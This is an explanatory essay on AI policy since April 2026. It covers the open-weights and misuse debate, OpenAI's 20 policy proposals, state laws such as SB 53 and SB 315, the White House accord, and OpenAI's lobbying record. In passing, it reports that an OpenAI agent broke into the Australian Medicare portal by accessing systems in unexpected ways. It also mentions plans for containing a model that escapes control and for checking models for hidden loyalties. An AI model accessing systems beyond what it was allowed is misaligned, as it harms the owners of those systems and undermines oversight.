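Spreading powerful AI widely protects against a dictator but gives more people the means to do harm. If one person could kill millions with it, it would be little help that most people would never misuse it. Suppose each holder of a dangerous system independently had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 0.3 per cent with three holders and 63 per cent with a thousand.

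Open-weight models make this problem harder because the people who run them can remove their safeguards. A company can close the account of a customer it notices planning an attack, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

The other drawback of having more developers is racing, which OpenAI feared when it wrote the charter. With more developers, an agreement to slow down is harder to reach and easier to break.

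Supporters of wide distribution reply that it also helps defenders. In the same autumn that criminals were using AI to break into networks, OpenAI's engineers used a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser, Deutscher reports. Once Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. The reply is much weaker for biology, because a new virus could spread around the world in weeks and people can't be protected as quickly as software can be updated. So the case for wide access depends partly on the ability in question, and it is consistent to want everyone to have good coding models but not models that can design pathogens.

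Neither company fully follows either argument in practice. Anthropic has never published the weights of a model and in July declined to endorse doing so, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI published the weights of two models in 2025, but despite Altman's talk of decentralized power, it keeps its strongest models closed, as does Anthropic, its main rival.

### Safeguards that each side could accept

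People who fear a seizure of power want limits on whoever is ahead in AI. Outside inspectors could check models for hidden loyalties. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, and require several people to approve any change to the refusal rules. Courts and legislatures would need the power to overrule a company, and preferably their own access to models as good as the company's. A government laboratory with a monopoly would not satisfy these people unless somebody else could check it.

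People who fear misuse would accept wide access if developers kept dangerous models on their own servers, watched for abuse and checked who was using the riskiest capabilities. They would want defenders to get a new model before the public does. They would also want shared safety thresholds to slow a race, so that no laboratory fell behind by being careful.

Most of these measures are compatible. Several competing companies could offer wide access to hosted models while independent inspectors monitored both the customers and the companies. Inspecting only the customers would not reduce the danger of a coup, though companies have an obvious reason to prefer it.

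Agreement is very hard to reach on whether developers should publish the weights of frontier models. Publication is the only form of access that a company can't later withdraw, so it offers the best protection against that company's power but the worst against someone who would use a laboratory to kill people. Some people on each side might accept a delay, with developers publishing a model once defenders had prepared for what it can do. Preparation might take months for software flaws, but it could take many years for pathogens, and by then the published model would do little to balance the power of whoever held the newest one.

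## Laws, voluntary commitments and lobbying since the post

Outside inspectors, binding limits on the leading laboratories and payments to people who lose their jobs would all need a government mandate. Since April 2026, governments have mostly asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. The few binding rules come from American states and the European Union, and none would compensate people who lose their jobs to AI.

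### What OpenAI proposed in April

On 6 April, four days before Altman asked for a society-wide response, OpenAI published a policy paper with 20 proposals for one. The company summarised them in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. Eleven are about sharing AI's gains, and nine are about managing its dangers, for example through audits of the most capable models and plans for containing a model that escapes control.

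OpenAI's most radical proposal is a public wealth fund. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), the government would manage the fund and AI companies would partly finance its launch. It would invest in AI firms and other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, much as Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil. OpenAI did not say how large the fund should be, how much the companies would contribute or who would provide the rest.

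*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a critical commentary on a Financial Times report, says Altman suggested giving 5 per cent of OpenAI to such a fund and wanted every leading AI company to do the same. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth about $62 billion, or roughly $180 per American. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, each American would get about $7 a year. At that rate, a yearly dividend of $1,000 would require a fund of about $8.5 trillion. The commentary also objects that a government that relied on AI companies' shares to pay its citizens would lose money whenever it restrained those companies.

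OpenAI also wants employers to try a 32-hour week. NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* reports that the trials would keep pay and output unchanged. Workers would have to produce 25 per cent more per hour, which means saving 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day. Few workers save that much time yet. Even at the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots and trained people to use them, only about a fifth of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. A firm whose staff did become 25 per cent more productive could instead keep the old hours and sell more, or dismiss a fifth of its staff. OpenAI leaves that choice to the employer, and a shorter week wouldn't help anyone who had been dismissed.

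OpenAI's tax proposal is meant to protect funding for America's safety net. Taxes on wages fund Social Security, the public pension system, so revenue would fall if machines did more of the work. OpenAI suggests relying more on taxes on corporate income and capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares), and perhaps taxing automated labour. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* that the proposal does not name a corporate tax rate.

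Whether a higher rate is needed depends on where the savings from automation go. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earns $60,000 with AI that costs $18,000. The government loses about $9,200 in payroll taxes, half of which the employer paid, as well as the employee's income tax. The firm's profit rises by about $46,600, and the 21 per cent federal corporate tax would collect about $9,800 of that. The existing tax would replace the lost payroll tax, but not the income tax. If competition forces the firm to pass its savings on to customers through lower prices, however, there will be little extra profit to tax. A tax on automated labour would avoid this problem, but automated labour would be hard to define, since even a spreadsheet does work that clerks used to do.

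OpenAI also proposed benefits that rise automatically when job losses from AI pass a set threshold. The threshold would be hard to choose because employment statistics differ so much. If it were 5 per cent, the 13 per cent gap in young workers' employment in the payroll records would have raised benefits, but the 2 per cent gap in the Census Bureau's household survey would not have.

### The charge of "regulatory nihilism"

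Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that the ideas were so politically difficult that they would not come about on their own. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes his conclusion that the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". In other words, OpenAI could look responsible while governments did nothing. Leicht wanted the industry to put its lobbyists and political money behind the ideas instead.

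Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, gave OpenAI credit for raising the subject but said she had heard all of it before, in nine Senate sessions on AI in 2023 and 2024. She thought the hard part was building ways to carry out the solutions. Salvaggio (2026) noted in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that OpenAI could act "tomorrow" on its own proposal to give the public a structured say in how it aligns its models.

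Others were more generous. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* called the paper more visionary than anything governments had produced. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has often fought OpenAI, thought it was a real improvement on the company's earlier documents and liked its ideas about audits and incident reports.

OpenAI had called its proposals early and exploratory, so the missing details don't prove that it was insincere. Its later actions are better evidence. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000. It had also written a detailed plan for federal legislation, but that plan covered the safety of frontier models, not taxes or incomes. Leicht's phrase is therefore too harsh for OpenAI's safety proposals but fairer for its economic ones, since offering research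 grants is much weaker support than campaigning for higher taxes on capital.

### Binding and voluntary measures

These are the main measures governments and companies have taken, including two state laws that are older than Altman's post:

| Measure | Content | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed before the post | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Binding |
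| Illinois's SB 315, May 2026 | Similar duties, plus outside audits | Legislation with binding duties |
| Federal testing agreements, May and August | The government examines frontier models | Voluntary |
| Amendment to the EU's AI Act, July | Postpones the duties for high-risk systems and bans "nudification" apps | Binding |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Safety teams, auditors, internal controls and board reviews | Voluntary |
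| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Voluntary |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, 23 November | A global framework for AI risks within a year | A request |

The Illinois bill, SB 315, goes furthest of the three state measures. It would require large developers to hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. New York's original bill contained a similar rule, but legislators removed it after the industry objected. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May.

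The federal government has relied on agreements. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI in early June, and a wider voluntary framework for government reviews followed in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the White House meeting that produced the framework.

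In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Outsiders can't tell whether the government treats all companies alike without knowing the basic procedure, such as which models it reviews and how long it has to review them. There is good reason to keep some test questions secret, since they could show attackers what to try, but that reason doesn't apply to the basic procedure.

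In the one-page accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible laws later. Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

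The companies set deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of independent directors to review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

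The accord does address a real problem. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, the controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agent did that when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Public deadlines also make a broken promise easier to notice. But if a company misses one, the White House can only apply political pressure, whereas a government can penalise a company that breaks a law.

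The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law, but the EU delayed parts of it in 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but leaves people without those protections while the technology is changing quickly. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the European Commission announced in December that the ban had begun to apply.

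International action has been weaker. The Next Web reported in November that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, had signed the Paris Call. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework with independent oversight, but governments don't have to do what he asks.

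### Pressure from voters

Local voters have had more power over data centres than over AI models. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly every ballot measure on them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, Political Wire reported. According to Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents worried about electricity bills, water and pollution.

These votes are strong evidence that people dislike having data centres nearby, but weaker evidence of what they think about superintelligence. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can still vote against a building that might raise their electricity bill. Other voters may fear AI itself, and have voted against data centres because a town can block a building but can't vote on how OpenAI tests its models.

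The same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. The law firm WilmerHale wrote that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, data centres and children's use of chatbots. According to the newsletter Transformer, AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump would have to sign any such bill, unless two thirds of each house voted to override him.

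### Less action on the economy than on safety

Much less has been done on the economic half of the response Altman asked for than on defences against new threats. Every American measure in the table concerns the safety of models, as do the Paris Call and most of what Guterres wants. None of them creates a wealth fund, moves taxes from labour to capital or pays people who have lost their jobs. According to *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026), Trump's March policy framework for Congress included help with skills and retraining, but it came before the post and its main aim was to discourage strong state laws.

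One reason is that the danger from models has been easier to see. An agent that breaks into a government website is an obvious failure, while economists still disagree about whether AI has caused young people's job losses. Safety promises are also much cheaper than transfers. A company can hire an auditor for a tiny fraction of its revenue, but replacing workers' lost wages could take a large part of what the owners of AI earn.

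The action on safety has also so far been narrower than the "society-wide" response Altman requested. The accord covers only six companies' own models, not the old weaknesses that attackers exploited elsewhere this autumn.

### OpenAI and the bills it opposed

The first major state safety bill OpenAI faced was California's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required safety plans before release, audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and would have created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Salvaggio notes that the bill closely resembles OpenAI's April 2026 paper. OpenAI opposed the bill and, after it passed, lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did.

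In a public letter at the time, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should write such rules. The second argument is reasonable, because people use AI models across state borders. But there was no federal law to replace the bill, so the veto initially left no such rules in place.

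California's next attempt, SB 53, required less and became law in 2025. While legislators were debating it, OpenAI sent a sheriff's deputy to Calvin's home with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. Platformer says OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing nonprofits that criticised it. Calvin accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI had some basis for asking about Musk, since Encode had filed a brief supporting his side in part of the case. But answering a subpoena takes time and lawyers, and a small nonprofit has far less of both than OpenAI. Other groups may have concluded that criticising the company was risky.

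OpenAI also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In 2023, TIME published a document in which the company argued that a general-purpose model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The argument has some merit, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. But it puts more of the responsibility on the businesses that use the model, and those businesses may know far less about its flaws. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with separate duties for general-purpose models. The earlier lobbying does not show that OpenAI caused this year's postponement.

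### The Illinois reversal

On 10 April, the day Altman wrote that democracy must remain more powerful than companies, *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quoted a WIRED report that OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill to limit AI companies' liability. The bill, SB 3444, covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would not be liable if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

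The word "recklessly" matters most here. A developer is reckless if it knows about a serious danger and ignores it, but only negligent if it never runs a test that any careful company would have run. Under the bill, victims of a negligent developer could have lost their claim because the disaster was large.

Fortune (2026) reported that experts did not expect the bill to pass, and that Anthropic supported a stricter one, SB 3261, which later became SB 315. In May, OpenAI changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it would help bring state and national standards together, and that people had mistaken its silence about liability for approval.

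This explanation is hard to accept in full. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes the shield as the bill's central provision, and a company that supports a bill normally supports its central provision unless it objects. Still, OpenAI publicly gave up the shield and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill with outside audits. Public criticism was probably a major reason for the change.

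### The laws OpenAI wants now

In June, OpenAI set out a national plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers would undergo yearly audits, report serious incidents, secure their models against theft and protect whistleblowers. CAISI would test the most capable models before release, and companies would get no blanket protection from liability. Altman met congressional leaders that week, and two representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

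SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted civilians at CAISI to oversee safety, whereas Trump's order assigned the National Security Agency to evaluate risks. This is a point in OpenAI's favour, since a civilian agency can usually tell the public more than an intelligence agency can.

But OpenAI would not let CAISI "approve or block deployments". If the agency found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it could recommend changes, but the company could still release the model. The company would have to publish the findings and explain its decision. If CAISI missed its deadline because it had too few staff, the company could release the model without a penalty. OpenAI argues that a new agency needs time to gain expertise, and that a slow one could keep useful models from people defending hospitals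 and power stations. Those are good reasons to limit the power to block a release, perhaps to a few extreme dangers, but weaker reasons to deny it altogether. Without that power, the final decision belongs to the company, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's claim that democracy should be stronger than companies.

Such a framework would also override state laws on the same risks. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar rules and Congress then makes them national. Lehane warns that a patchwork of different laws would confuse people and take money from safety, especially at start-ups. That danger seems modest for now, because Lehane praises California, New York and Illinois for aligning their laws, and the Illinois bill applies only to the largest developers. A single national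 law would still be simpler, but if it were weak, states could no longer make up for it with their own laws.

### Money in elections

OpenAI's leaders have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Goldman reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that favours industry-friendly AI policy, and that Lehane is considered a force behind the group. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Calvin complained that the group was "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

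Brockman's donations are his own, and he may hold views that OpenAI doesn't share. But OpenAI later named the RAISE Act as one of three models for a national law. A legislator who had seen what happened to Bores could reasonably doubt whether the company's leaders wanted such laws or had only accepted them once they passed.

### When lobbying weakens democracy

Legislators need to hear from AI companies, which know more than anyone about how their models work and what a rule would cost. Lobbying is an ordinary part of democracy when companies make their case openly, other people can answer it and legislators remain free to refuse. Niedermeyer's testimony is a good example, because OpenAI took a position, critics attacked it, and the company withdrew the part they disliked most.

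Lobbying does more harm when it makes opponents afraid to speak, or legislators afraid to act. Suppose a group spends $10 million to defeat one legislator who wrote an AI law. Its adverts don't need to mention AI, so voters may never consider the law, but every other legislator learns that writing one could bring similar spending against them. The same objection applies to groups that want stricter rules if they spend this way. In November, according to Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well, so money did not guarantee the result.

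It also matters whether a company supports binding rules when they could actually pass, because praising regulation in general commits it to nothing. OpenAI's record has improved by this standard. It fought SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed SB 315 in 2026, although this year's incidents may have made some regulation look unavoidable.

The strongest support for Altman's claim that democracy "remains" more powerful than companies comes from the states, which passed safety laws that parts of the industry had opposed. In Washington, the companies have mostly made promises they could abandon. If the new Congress writes a bill letting CAISI block a dangerous model, OpenAI will have to choose between its own blueprint and Altman's principle.
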